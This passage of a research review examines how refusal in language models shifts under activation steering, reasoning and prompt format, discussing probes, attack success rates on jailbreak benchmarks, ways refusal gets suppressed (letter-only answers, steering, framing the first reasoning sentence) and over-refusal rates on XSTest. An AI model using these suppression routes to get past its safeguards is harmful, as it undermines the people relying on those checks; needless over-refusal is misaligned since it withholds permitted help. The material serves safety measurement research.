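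A refusal rate describes only one context, even after an experimenter has separated out the filter. Jordan asked models for negative opinions about types of institutions. Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after first responding to a more extreme version of the request, which it usually declined at least in part. Asking for the more extreme version first lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance from 24.7% to 1.7%.

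Providers can also change a deployed system without changing its name. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's study had no fixed version, so the same tests run later might measure a different system. If a switching point moves between two dates, the cause could be a new model, a new filter or both.

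## Observations within a single response or conversation

In the experiments so far, researchers varied a quantity such as α or m step by step. They can also follow a model along its own output and look for positions where refusal suddenly appears or disappears. A jump between positions is harder to interpret than a jump in an interpolation, where each point comes from a separate run and only α differs. Neighboring positions in an output contain different tokens, and some tokens change the task. For example, a model has to start answering after the marker that ends its reasoning. A jump there may be an ordinary response to a large change in the input, so it is weak evidence of a threshold.

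Most of this research concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A sudden change during a response could mean that the model crosses a threshold at that point. But the outcome may have been settled much earlier, or the tool researchers use to read the activations may have created the change.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that converts the vector h at one position into a refusal score:

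refusal score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

They trained the weights w and the constant b on last-layer vectors from a single position, the final token of the fixed template that closes the chain of thought. The refusal examples came from harmful requests that the model declined, and the normal answers from harmless conversations. With 256 examples, the probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

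They then applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. Because chains of thought vary widely in length, they rescaled the positions to run from 0 to 100. In models with poor safety scores, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs), the refusal score rose gradually, leveled off and then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, a drop called the refusal cliff. Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking, which have better safety scores, had little or no cliff, and their refusal scores sometimes rose at the end.

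The rescaling makes the fall look steeper because, in a sequence of 2,000 tokens, each unit on the scale covers 20 tokens, so the whole closing template fits into the last unit. But the rescaling does not explain the difference between the models, since all of them were rescaled in the same way.

Before the fall, the poorly aligned models scored about as high as well-aligned ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models recognize harmful requests and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention at the last moment. The fall was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short made the fall smaller and made the models refuse more often.

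To find the components responsible, Yin and colleagues used the probe to score each attention head's contribution at the cliff separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score toward compliance. Switching off the strongest 3% reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. This is good evidence that these heads affect refusal, because it is based on the models' replies and not only on the probe. Yin and colleagues do not consider it a practical fix, since removing heads can damage other abilities and other components may compensate for the loss.

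Their proposed repair is further training on 700 of about 40,000 training examples. To choose them, they subtracted each example's final refusal score from its highest score during the reasoning, and kept the examples with the largest difference. The table gives attack success rates for the two distilled models on two sets of harmful requests.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
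|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded before and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most one percentage point. The comparison does not include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so the improvement may come from safety training in general rather than from selecting examples by their cliffs. Yin and colleagues also do not report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

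### A drop at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a sudden drop in reasoning models' refusal signal at the start of reasoning. They paired three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. They took refusal directions from the chat models and measured how far each model's activations pointed along them at each token. The signals of the paired models were partly aligned while the models read a harmful request. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's signal dropped while the chat model's stayed high.

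The size of the effect varied greatly. Relative to the average strength of the signals, the gap between the paired models widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A larger effect did not mean less safety, since the 7-billion-parameter model answered 49% of harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter model answered 37%.

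This drop may largely reflect how reasoning models begin to write rather than a decision to comply. A chat model that refuses typically starts with "I'm sorry", while these reasoning models nearly always start their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. In the last layer of one model, "Okay" and "Alright" had almost all the probability. The 8-billion-parameter model's signal also dropped on harmless requests.

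The first token of the reasoning still has a large effect. When Yang, Yu and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", the attack success rate fell from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer phrases did not work consistently better. The researchers also trained a single artificial token, a vector of about 4,000 numbers, which reduced the rates to 2% and 5% when inserted just before the reasoning. When they trained such a token for the beginning of the prompt instead, the rates rose above their original values, to 42% and 65%.

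The artificial token that brought these improvements also raised the over-refusal score on XSTest, from 5% to 12% in the larger model and from 13% to 37% in the smaller one. It gave less protection against jailbreaks, perhaps because these can prevent a model from recognizing harm. For comparison, the researchers tested an existing method that trains the whole model on 1,000 safety examples. It nearly eliminated successful attacks with plain harmful requests, which supports the suspicion that small training sets can work even when the examples aren't selected by cliff size.

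### What the probes measure

The cliff and the first-token drop occur in the same two distilled models. In the cliff, the refusal signal stays high throughout the reasoning and disappears at the end. In the first-token drop, which uses a different measure, the signal falls as soon as the reasoning starts. The two drops therefore cannot both mark the moment when the model loses the same intention to refuse.

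The training data of Yin and colleagues' probe may explain part of the disagreement. Its refusal examples all involved harmful requests and its normal answers all involved harmless ones, so it was not trained to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests that the model answered. It was also trained only on the last position. Its high scores earlier in the reasoning may therefore mean that the model has recognized harm, not that it intends to refuse. At the last position, where the probe was trained, its low score correctly predicts compliance. If this explanation is right, part of the cliff comes from a change in what the probe measures between the earlier positions and the last one.

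A model can detect harm in a request without refusing it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a method that translates the activations of a medical model into words. While the model was reading a request, the translations showed signs of concern about safety for 11 of the 14 harmful requests it went on to refuse, for six harmful requests it answered, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only at the start of the answer, and they never appeared for the six harmful requests it answered. In those cases, an intention to refuse never formed, rather than forming and then being lost. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the suspicion about the cliff.

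Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared reasoning that ended in refusal with reasoning that ended in compliance. At each position, they divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the variation within the groups. In all the models they examined, this ratio was high at the first token of the reasoning, low in the middle and high again at the end. If models recognize harm in both groups, the activations in the middle should look alike. But the wording also varies most in the middle, which increases the variation within each group and lowers the ratio, so the dip may be partly an artifact of this varied wording.

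The cliff seems to show a real difference in how safer and less safe models finish their reasoning, but it is weak evidence that a model intends to refuse and then suddenly switches to answering. A better test would train a separate probe for each stage of the reasoning, using only harmful requests, some that the model refused and some that it answered.

### Resampling from partial reasoning

Researchers can stop a chain of thought partway, generate many continuations from that point and count how many end in refusal. This method doesn't require probes, and it restores some experimental control because all the continuations share the same beginning.

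In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers for each chain. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models they tested, answers varied less when the chain of thought was fixed than when only the prompt was, so the written reasoning influences the outcome.

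To find the point where the outcome becomes settled, researchers started with the prompt alone, added one sentence of the reasoning at a time, and had the model write the rest ten times at each step. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation between outcomes dropped sharply near the beginning, often after the first sentence. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually.

The choice of prompts limits what these curves can show. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts for each model whose outcome varied strongly between chains of thought (a standard deviation of at least 0.43, where the maximum is about 0.5) but hardly at all once the whole chain was fixed (0.03 or less on average). This selection guaranteed that the variation would fall somewhere along the chain, so only the location and steepness of the fall are findings. The results do not describe typical requests, many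 of which a model always refuses or always answers.

The first sentence of a response can strongly affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. When the first sentence stated that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, all 15 continuations from the distilled Llama model refused. When it presented the question as something the model itself was trying to figure out, the average compliance score was 0.98. The same two sentences had similar effects in a distilled Qwen model, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00, perhaps because both models learned from the same teacher.

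Two such sentences are similar in meaning, but we have no scale between them on which to measure a transition width. The result is best described as an early commitment, in which one sentence makes one kind of continuation much more likely and the following sentences add to its effect.

Ri and colleagues found even earlier signs of the outcome on a broader set of prompts. A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted refusal or compliance with scores of 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance) across four models. The token itself predicted the outcome poorly. Within the prompt, the signal was weak at most positions and rose sharply near the end.

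They also cut chains of thought short at various points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured disagreement as the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of these answers that are refusals. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% of the answers agree. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. Compared with answering directly, reasoning changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

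A model's written reasoning can look like deliberation without affecting the result. Ri and colleagues identified passages where the text switched from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance, or the reverse. About 74% of these switches occurred when at least 95% of sampled answers already agreed. Someone reading only the text might think the model decided at one of these switches, long after the outcome was settled.

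The two resampling studies are compatible if the prompt largely determines the outcome for most requests and the first few sentences determine it for many of the rest. GPT-OSS-20B is a partial exception, since Yamaguchi and colleagues saw gradual changes even in its individual chains of thought. The cause is unclear because the model had explicit safety training that taught it to reason about rules, but is also larger than the distilled model.

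Some kinds of decision form later. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured which action an agent would take if forced to act at successive points in its reasoning. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also stated a choice, the preference almost always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Settling means only that no later change occurred, so even a preference that changed at random would have a settling point.

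*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resamples from points along an output and uses a statistical model to test whether and where the distribution of outcomes changes abruptly. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not apply such a test to their curves, but researchers could use this method to test for abruptness more strictly.

### When the answer must be a letter

The required answer format can also determine whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused some of these questions when they could answer freely, but almost never refused when they had to choose A, B, C or D.

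The researchers translated the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token to see how a single prediction develops. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. With open questions, the probability of "I", which begins nearly all of Llama's refusals, grew gradually from about layer 11. These results show how a prediction changes from layer to layer, not how it responds to a gradual change in the question.

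The drop in refusals came from the instruction to reply with only a letter. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding this instruction lowered the probability of the refusal token from about 50% to 5% and raised that of the correct letter to about 75%. When the options were shown without the instruction, much of the refusal remained. Part of the drop occurred because the letter and the refusal compete for the first position in the reply, as "Sure" and "Sorry" did in the earlier example. But Llama's activations also extended only about a third as far along the refusal direction in the multiple-choice format as in the open form, which suggests that the tendency to refuse was itself weaker.

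Disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letters in Llama raised the probability of the refusal token from less than 1% to about 5%, while the correct letter still had about 65%. These heads therefore explain only a small part of the suppression. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not bring refusal back.

### After the push ends

If an operator steers a model for a while and then stops, the changed behavior may disappear or persist. If it persists, the model may have two stable internal states, as in the systems with hysteresis described earlier, or it may just be continuing the text it has already written.

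Liu tested whether the behavior continued after steering stopped, using the neurons that switch arithmetic and language. Multiplication continued on only 8 to 33% of prompts, while Chinese continued on 83 to 100%. Liu then gave the model an opening in Chinese without activating the neuron. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 when the opening was in English. The text already written is therefore enough to explain why the language persists, without any lasting change inside the network.

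The model can also go back to refusing if the push on a neuron ends early. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the change lasted only if the push continued for about 32 tokens. Pushing a different neuron in a Qwen model had a lasting effect immediately. These results are for single neurons, so they may not apply to steering vectors made from many prompts.

The apparent switching point depends on how much of the reply an experimenter reads. Close to the lowest effective strength, Liu's language neuron took 96 tokens to produce Chinese, but at a somewhat higher strength the first token was Chinese.

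In reasoning models, the chain of thought can sustain a behavior after the steering that produced it is removed. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a distilled Llama model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. Steering was less effective when the model kept its original reasoning than when it had no reasoning, so the original reasoning helped to restore refusal. But when they removed the steering and kept only the reasoning written under it, the model still complied with 48% of the requests. They tested one model with greedy decoding and did not establish which parts of the reasoning mattered.

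A steered model can return to the original question partway through a response while the steering is still applied, so the start of a response does not always predict the rest. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself, remarked that something was wrong and returned to the question. Smaller models did so less often. Disabling 26 internal features related to staying on topic reduced the rate of repeated attempts to answer by 25%.

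Liu's result is evidence against a hidden switch inside the network, but the growing text can still act as memory. None of these studies tested for hysteresis directly by gradually raising the strength and then lowering it, as suggested earlier.

### Across the turns of a conversation

An informal, exploratory study followed 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 of them, the model had instructions never to use contractions, and in the other 12, the user tried to get around its safety training. The model eventually stopped following its instructions or safety training in 21 dialogues, and the study classified 20 of these failures as sudden, most often around turn 10.

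The study is weak evidence of a threshold. It recorded activations only at every fifth turn, so it could not follow a change inside the model from one turn to the next. A rule against contractions also tends to fail suddenly even if the probability of using one rises slowly, because a reply either contains a contraction or does not. Once a contraction appears, it serves as an example for later replies. All 12 safety dialogues ended in failure, so there are no successful ones for comparison.

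Other studies describe gradual drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports 100 simulations of each type of conversation, each up to 15 turns long. On average, the models' activations moved away from their usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed close to it in those about coding and writing. These averages could hide sudden changes in individual conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

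A model that breaks an instruction can start following it again later in the conversation. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to follow fixed rules, including a word limit, while the user made conflicting requests about style. It exceeded the limit on the second and third turns, then met it on the fourth after a reminder of the rules. One example cannot show how often reminders work, but the violation in this case was not a stable state, since it ended after one reminder.

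Sentence-level resampling could be extended to conversations. Researchers could save a dialogue after every turn, generate many next replies from each saved version, and plot the share that break a given rule. A slow rise in this share before the first violation would mean that the failure only looked sudden, while a jump would point to the user message or reply that caused it.

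## How much of the sharpness comes from the measurement

The shape of a response curve depends on the model and on how researchers score each reply, combine results across prompts and choose which values to test. Any of these choices can make a smooth change look abrupt or hide an abrupt one.

### Thresholds and averages

Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 100, and the rating rises steadily from 20 at α = 0 to 80 at α = 1. A researcher counts every rating of 50 or more as a successful attack. In a second invented experiment, each of 100 prompts switches from always refusing to always complying, the first at α = 0.01, the second at 0.02 and so on up to 1.

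| α | Harm rating | Successful attack? | Prompt 30 | Refusal rate over 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | No | Refuses | 100% |
| 0.2 | 32 | No | Refuses | 80% |
| 0.4 | 44 | No | Complies | 60% |
| 0.6 | 56 | Yes | Complies | 40% |
| 0.8 | 68 | Yes | Complies | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | Yes | Complies | 0% |

In the first experiment, the attack goes from failure to success at α = 0.5, although the rating rises by only 0.6 points for every 0.01 of α. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that applying a threshold to a score can produce a jump, no matter how small the steps in the score are. Real ratings vary from reply to reply, which makes the change more gradual. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the attack success rate has a transition width of 0.21, about a quarter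 of the rating's width of 0.8.

In the second experiment, the refusal rate is a straight line even though no prompt changes gradually. More generally, if each prompt's curve has a width w, the switching points have a spread s (measured between the 10th and 90th percentiles), and both follow normal distributions, then

width of the average curve = √(w² + s²)

Abrupt prompts with w = 0.1 and s = 0.4 and gradual prompts with w = 0.4 and s = 0.1 both give an average curve with a width of 0.41, so this width alone doesn't show whether individual prompts change abruptly or gradually. But if the average curve is steep, at least some prompts must change at least that steeply, because its slope is the average of their slopes.

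In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found hidden jumps of this kind while training a small model to add three-digit numbers. They tracked the model's error on individual examples. Grouping examples with similar error curves separated the digit positions, and splitting the curves further by direction in weight space also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit.

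Averaging can also create a pattern that no individual prompt shows. If half the prompts switch gradually between α = 0 and 0.3 and the other half between 0.7 and 1, the average stays at 50% from 0.3 to 0.7 and then appears to cross a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that pooling easy and hard cases can produce an apparent threshold.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

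The best-known argument about misleading sharpness concerns emergent abilities, which smaller language models lack and larger ones have, often after a sudden improvement. Here researchers vary the size of the model instead of α. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the metric. Let p be the probability that a model gets one token right, and suppose that p rises smoothly with size. If an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

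accuracy ≈ p^L

whereas the average number of wrong tokens is L·(1 − p). These are the values for an answer of ten tokens:

| p | Accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy seems to rise suddenly near the end, even though the number of errors falls steadily. Small test sets make the rise look more sudden, because a model that is right once in 1,000 tries will usually score zero on 100 questions. Testing too few large models can have the same effect.

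Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on longer answers appeared to jump, but an error count based on the same outputs improved smoothly, and larger test sets showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, switching to the squared error of the model's probabilities removed the jumps on multiple-choice tests.

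Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses two sets of exam questions to test models at different stages of training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error all improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures of generated text, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training.

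Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation. They trained small transformers to add numbers, from hundreds of random starting points. At many model sizes, the trained models fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than those in training and one that could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

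Resetting the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retraining it 80 times produced the same split. Some versions learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while others stayed near 0%. A jump between two particular models can therefore be real while the probability of success changes gradually. However, the group of successful addition models appeared abruptly at a minimum model size.

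The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that researchers still cannot say which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### How far the argument applies to refusal

Scoring with a threshold can make a gradual change look abrupt, and refusal rates and attack success rates usually rest on yes-or-no scores. For example, one of the steep curves that Chen and colleagues found when adding noise to weights became smooth under a continuous score. But a threshold cannot explain activation plateaus, which appear even when the effect is measured as a continuous distance between output vectors.

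The formula p^L matters less when the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, but it can matter a great deal for harmful answers. Suppose dangerous instructions have five steps, and the model gives each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. A strict judge, who requires all five, marks the reply as harmful with probability q^5. A cautious judge, who objects to any correct step, marks it as harmful with probability 1 − (1 − q)^5. The first probability reaches 50% at q = 0.87 and the second at q = 0.13, so the two judges would report very different switching points for the same model.

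Both judges may be right. If incomplete instructions are useless to an attacker, the risk does rise steeply near the end, and the strict judge measures it correctly. The continuous measure is then useful as a warning, because it shows the model approaching that point while the attack success rate is still close to zero.

### Measures of refusal that disagree

The measure can also determine whether steering seems to work at all. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B toward admitting ignorance on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. Kazei added a refusal direction once, at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote its reply. Steering strengths are relative to the typical length of the activation.

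| Steering strength | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that open like a refusal | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Replies judged to be refusals | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |

The steering vector's control is almost complete at a strength of 0.9 when judged by the first token. But most of the replies opened with a phrase such as "As of" and then answered the question. When Kazei forced the unsteered model to begin with a refusal opener, about a third of the replies ended as refusals, similar to the share with steering. The vector therefore seems to control the opening, and the rest depends on how the model continues its own text. These are refusals for lack of knowledge, so the gap between the first token and the full reply may be different for harmful requests.

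Some measures become less reliable as steering gets stronger. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) compared a keyword search for refusals with an independent judge on 160 replies, half of which were refusals. The search found only 57.5% of the refusals, mainly because it missed replies that decline without a standard phrase. The two agreed on 78% of replies overall, but only 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at a strength of 20, where the output had often collapsed into repetition. In a balanced sample, 50% is chance level. An error that grows with steering strength changes the shape of the response curve and can create a false decline, whereas a constant error would mostly rescale the curve. The percentages at each strength are uncertain because each is based on only 20 replies.

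Measures of refusal and harm can also disagree on coherent text. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on harmful fine-tuning, a search for refusal phrases and a harm classifier gave conflicting results for 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful prompts (about 11%). In 92% of these cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe.

This disagreement affects how well one defense, freezing some of the layers during fine-tuning, appears to work. In OLMo-2-13B, 23 to 63% of replies were unsafe with the defense, depending on the run, compared with 89 to 95% without it. The refusal rate with the defense was at most 1%, which on its own would suggest that the defense failed completely. Across the six models tested, two thirds of the replies that were rated safe but had no refusal phrase contained a legal or ethical warning.

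Partial answers cause a similar problem. In Larsen's tests, counting them as compliance reduced the average share of prompts with more than one label from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals reduced it to 11.4%.

An exploratory forum study found a larger gap between activations and behavior. The experimenter fine-tuned two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Measured from a model trained only on good advice, the activations moved 28% as far with 5% bad advice as with 100%. Judges who read the replies noticed little until all the advice was bad. When the experimenter used prompts optimized to expose the problem, they noticed little until half of it was bad.

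The same training change appears early and gradually in the model's activations but late and abruptly in its replies. Some of the distance between activations may be a harmless effect of training on different text, so a 28% shift does not mean that the model is 28% misaligned.

### Finding a transition without choosing a behavior first

Arnold and colleagues' comparison of whole output distributions, mentioned earlier, works as follows. For each candidate point between two tested values, they take the L nearest values on the left and the L nearest on the right. They average the model's output distributions on each side and calculate how far apart the two averages are. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

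D = ½ · Σ_x |p_left(x) − p_right(x)|

The sum runs over all possible texts x. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. A peak in D marks a possible transition.

Suppose that the model has only two possible replies, a refusal and a compliant answer, and that L = 2. The probability of refusal is 95% at α = 0.1 and 0.2, 90% at 0.3, 20% at 0.4, 10% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.6.

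| Candidate point | Average refusal on the left | Average refusal on the right | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 92.5% | 15% | 0.775 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 7.5% | 0.475 |

The peak at 0.35 matches the drop between 0.3 and 0.4. If the refusal rate instead fell by 10 percentage points at every step, D would be 0.2 at every candidate point, with no peak.

Real models can write far too many texts to list, so Arnold and colleagues estimate the distance from samples, using the probability that the model assigns to each sampled text. In the experiment that asked whether a number is larger than 42, they drew 10,280 replies of ten tokens for each number. They mostly used a measure that varies less between samples:

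D = ½ · Σ_x (p_left(x) − p_right(x))² / (p_left(x) + p_right(x))

The method can find changes that nobody thought to look for, but it does not show whether they matter. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two. A switch from "I'm sorry" to "I cannot" could produce as high a peak as a switch from refusal to compliance. Small differences also add up over many tokens, so reply length affects the result.

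The result also depends on L. With L = 1, Arnold and colleagues found peaks during the training of a Pythia model that came from single saved versions, where the output changed and then returned almost to its earlier state at the next version. A larger L averages out such outliers but also blurs the location of a real transition.

### Coarse grids and noisy replies

An experiment cannot measure a transition width smaller than the distance between its tested values. Khan and colleagues looked for the lowest strength at which each of 100 features raised Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, testing strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Of the 88 features that reached this target, 87 did so at 2, 3 or 5. This clustering comes from the choice of tested strengths, since a feature that reaches the target at 3.1 is recorded as 5.

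The remaining 12 features never reached the target, and in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 did not. An average that leaves them out makes steering look easier than it is. With a larger dictionary of features, raising the target from 5 to 20 percentage points increased the share of features that never reached it from 3% to 30%. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a related problem in training, where saving the model infrequently may make separate improvements seem simultaneous.

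Testing only a few prompts also limits what a jump can show. In another of Kazei's tests, a single feature made a refusal opener the most likely first token on 0 of 30 questions at a strength of 200 and on all 30 at 750. The probability of these openers also rose from about 0 to 1, so the jump does not come from a yes-or-no score. But the true share of questions affected at 750 could still be as low as 88%, and the transition could be anywhere between the two strengths.

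Sampling adds random bumps to a curve. If the true refusal rate is 50% at two neighboring values of α, and the experimenter draws 30 independent replies at each, the measured rates will differ by at least 25 percentage points about 5% of the time. A long sweep will therefore probably contain at least one such false jump.

Larsen measured how often a few replies misrepresent a model's usual response to a prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply matched the majority label of 20 replies at various temperatures 92.5% of the time. The match rate rose to 95.1% for the majority of three replies and 97.8% for the majority of ten.

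Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness, but not small numerical differences between runs. Five greedy runs gave the same text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and only 17.6% with Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 5 to 12% of prompts received different labels across such runs. Some of this came from the judge, which labeled identical replies differently for 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen2.5 gave the same reply five times. A prompt near its switching point can therefore seem to flip back and forth along α even if the underlying change is steady.

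### A test that could separate a switch from an artifact

A sound test would record the model's probabilities alongside its judged replies. One continuous measure, which *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses for models that process images and text, is the log-odds that the reply starts with a refusal token:

refusal score = log(total probability of refusal tokens) − log(total probability of all other tokens)

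If this score changes at a constant rate while the refusal rate jumps, the softmax or the scoring rule creates the sharpness. If the score jumps too, the cause lies earlier in the network. Kazei's results show why a judge should also assess the complete replies, preferably with separate labels for partial answers and nonsense. Researchers should then repeat the analysis with other thresholds. Lee and colleagues did this when they restored a damaged model's refusals by copying in activations from the original model. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain layer, which they defined as the first to restore half of the possible refusals. Changing the threshold to a quarter or three quarters left the shallower transitions in Llama-3.1-8B unchanged and moved the deeper ones further down.

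With enough sampled replies at each value of α, researchers could estimate a switching point and a transition width for every prompt. Reporting the distributions of both would show whether the average changes gradually because behavior changes gradually on each prompt, or because it changes abruptly at different values of α on different prompts.

If refusal drops between α = 0.5 and 0.6, the next sweep should test values in between, such as 0.51 and 0.52, and use new replies so that a chance fluctuation in the first set isn't counted again. Arnold and colleagues' method can help check whether the new grid is fine enough. With L = 1 and their preferred measure, halving the spacing reduces the peak to about a quarter if the change is smooth on that scale. If the peak barely shrinks, nearly all the change still lies between two neighboring values, and the grid is still too coarse.

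Experimenters should sweep α both up and down. If the results differ within one conversation, the cause could be hysteresis, but a difference between separate runs would suggest an error or a change in the system. Steering experiments should also test negative strengths. When Kazei steered Qwen away from refusal on 30 questions it had refused, the share of responses judged to be refusals fell from 100% to 40% at a strength of −0.3 and to 17% at −1.2. This effect was much larger than the effect of steering toward refusal on questions Qwen had answered wrongly.

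Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the push alone. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei's refusal direction turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into refusals at strengths below 1, compared with 3 to 20% for two random directions. In Qwen, one random direction also removed some refusals, but only at a strength above 1. For interpolation, a good control is a pair of prompts that the model refuses equally often. If the output also switches between those two, the switch is not specific to refusal.

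Kazei's study includes several of these checks: first-token measures, judged replies, pushes in both directions and random controls. But its main sweep tests only six strengths and averages the results over 30 questions, so it cannot show how abruptly the model switches on any one question.

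## What the evidence means for steering as a safety control

An operator who steers a deployed model chooses a strength and applies it to requests that nobody has tested. Doing so safely requires some form of the monotonic-control assumption. Let E(x, m) be the probability that a model shows the intended behavior on input x at steering strength m. The assumption is that

E(x, m₂) ≥ E(x, m₁) whenever m₂ > m₁

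for every input x and all strengths in the working range. In practice, people may rely on any of four different claims.

| Claim | What must be true as m rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On average | The mean of E over many inputs does not fall | Often true at moderate strengths |
| For every input | E does not fall on any single input | False for many vectors |
| Across the whole range | E does not fall at any strength the operator can set | False if the range includes collapse |
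| Without side effects | Other safety properties do not get worse | False in several studies |

Even the first claim has exceptions. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, the standard refusal vector made Qwen2.5-7B refuse less. Anti-steerable inputs contradict the second claim, and inverted-U curves contradict the third.

### Choosing a strength when some requests reverse

Suppose an operator steers a model to refuse harmful requests more often, and measures the refusal rate on each of 100 requests separately. In this invented example, steering raises the refusal rate on 90 requests and lowers it on the other 10.

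| Steering strength m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on each of the 90 requests | 80% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Refusal rate on each of the 10 requests | 95% | 93% | 80% | 60% |
| Average over all 100 | 81.5% | 90.3% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| Lowest rate on any request | 80% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

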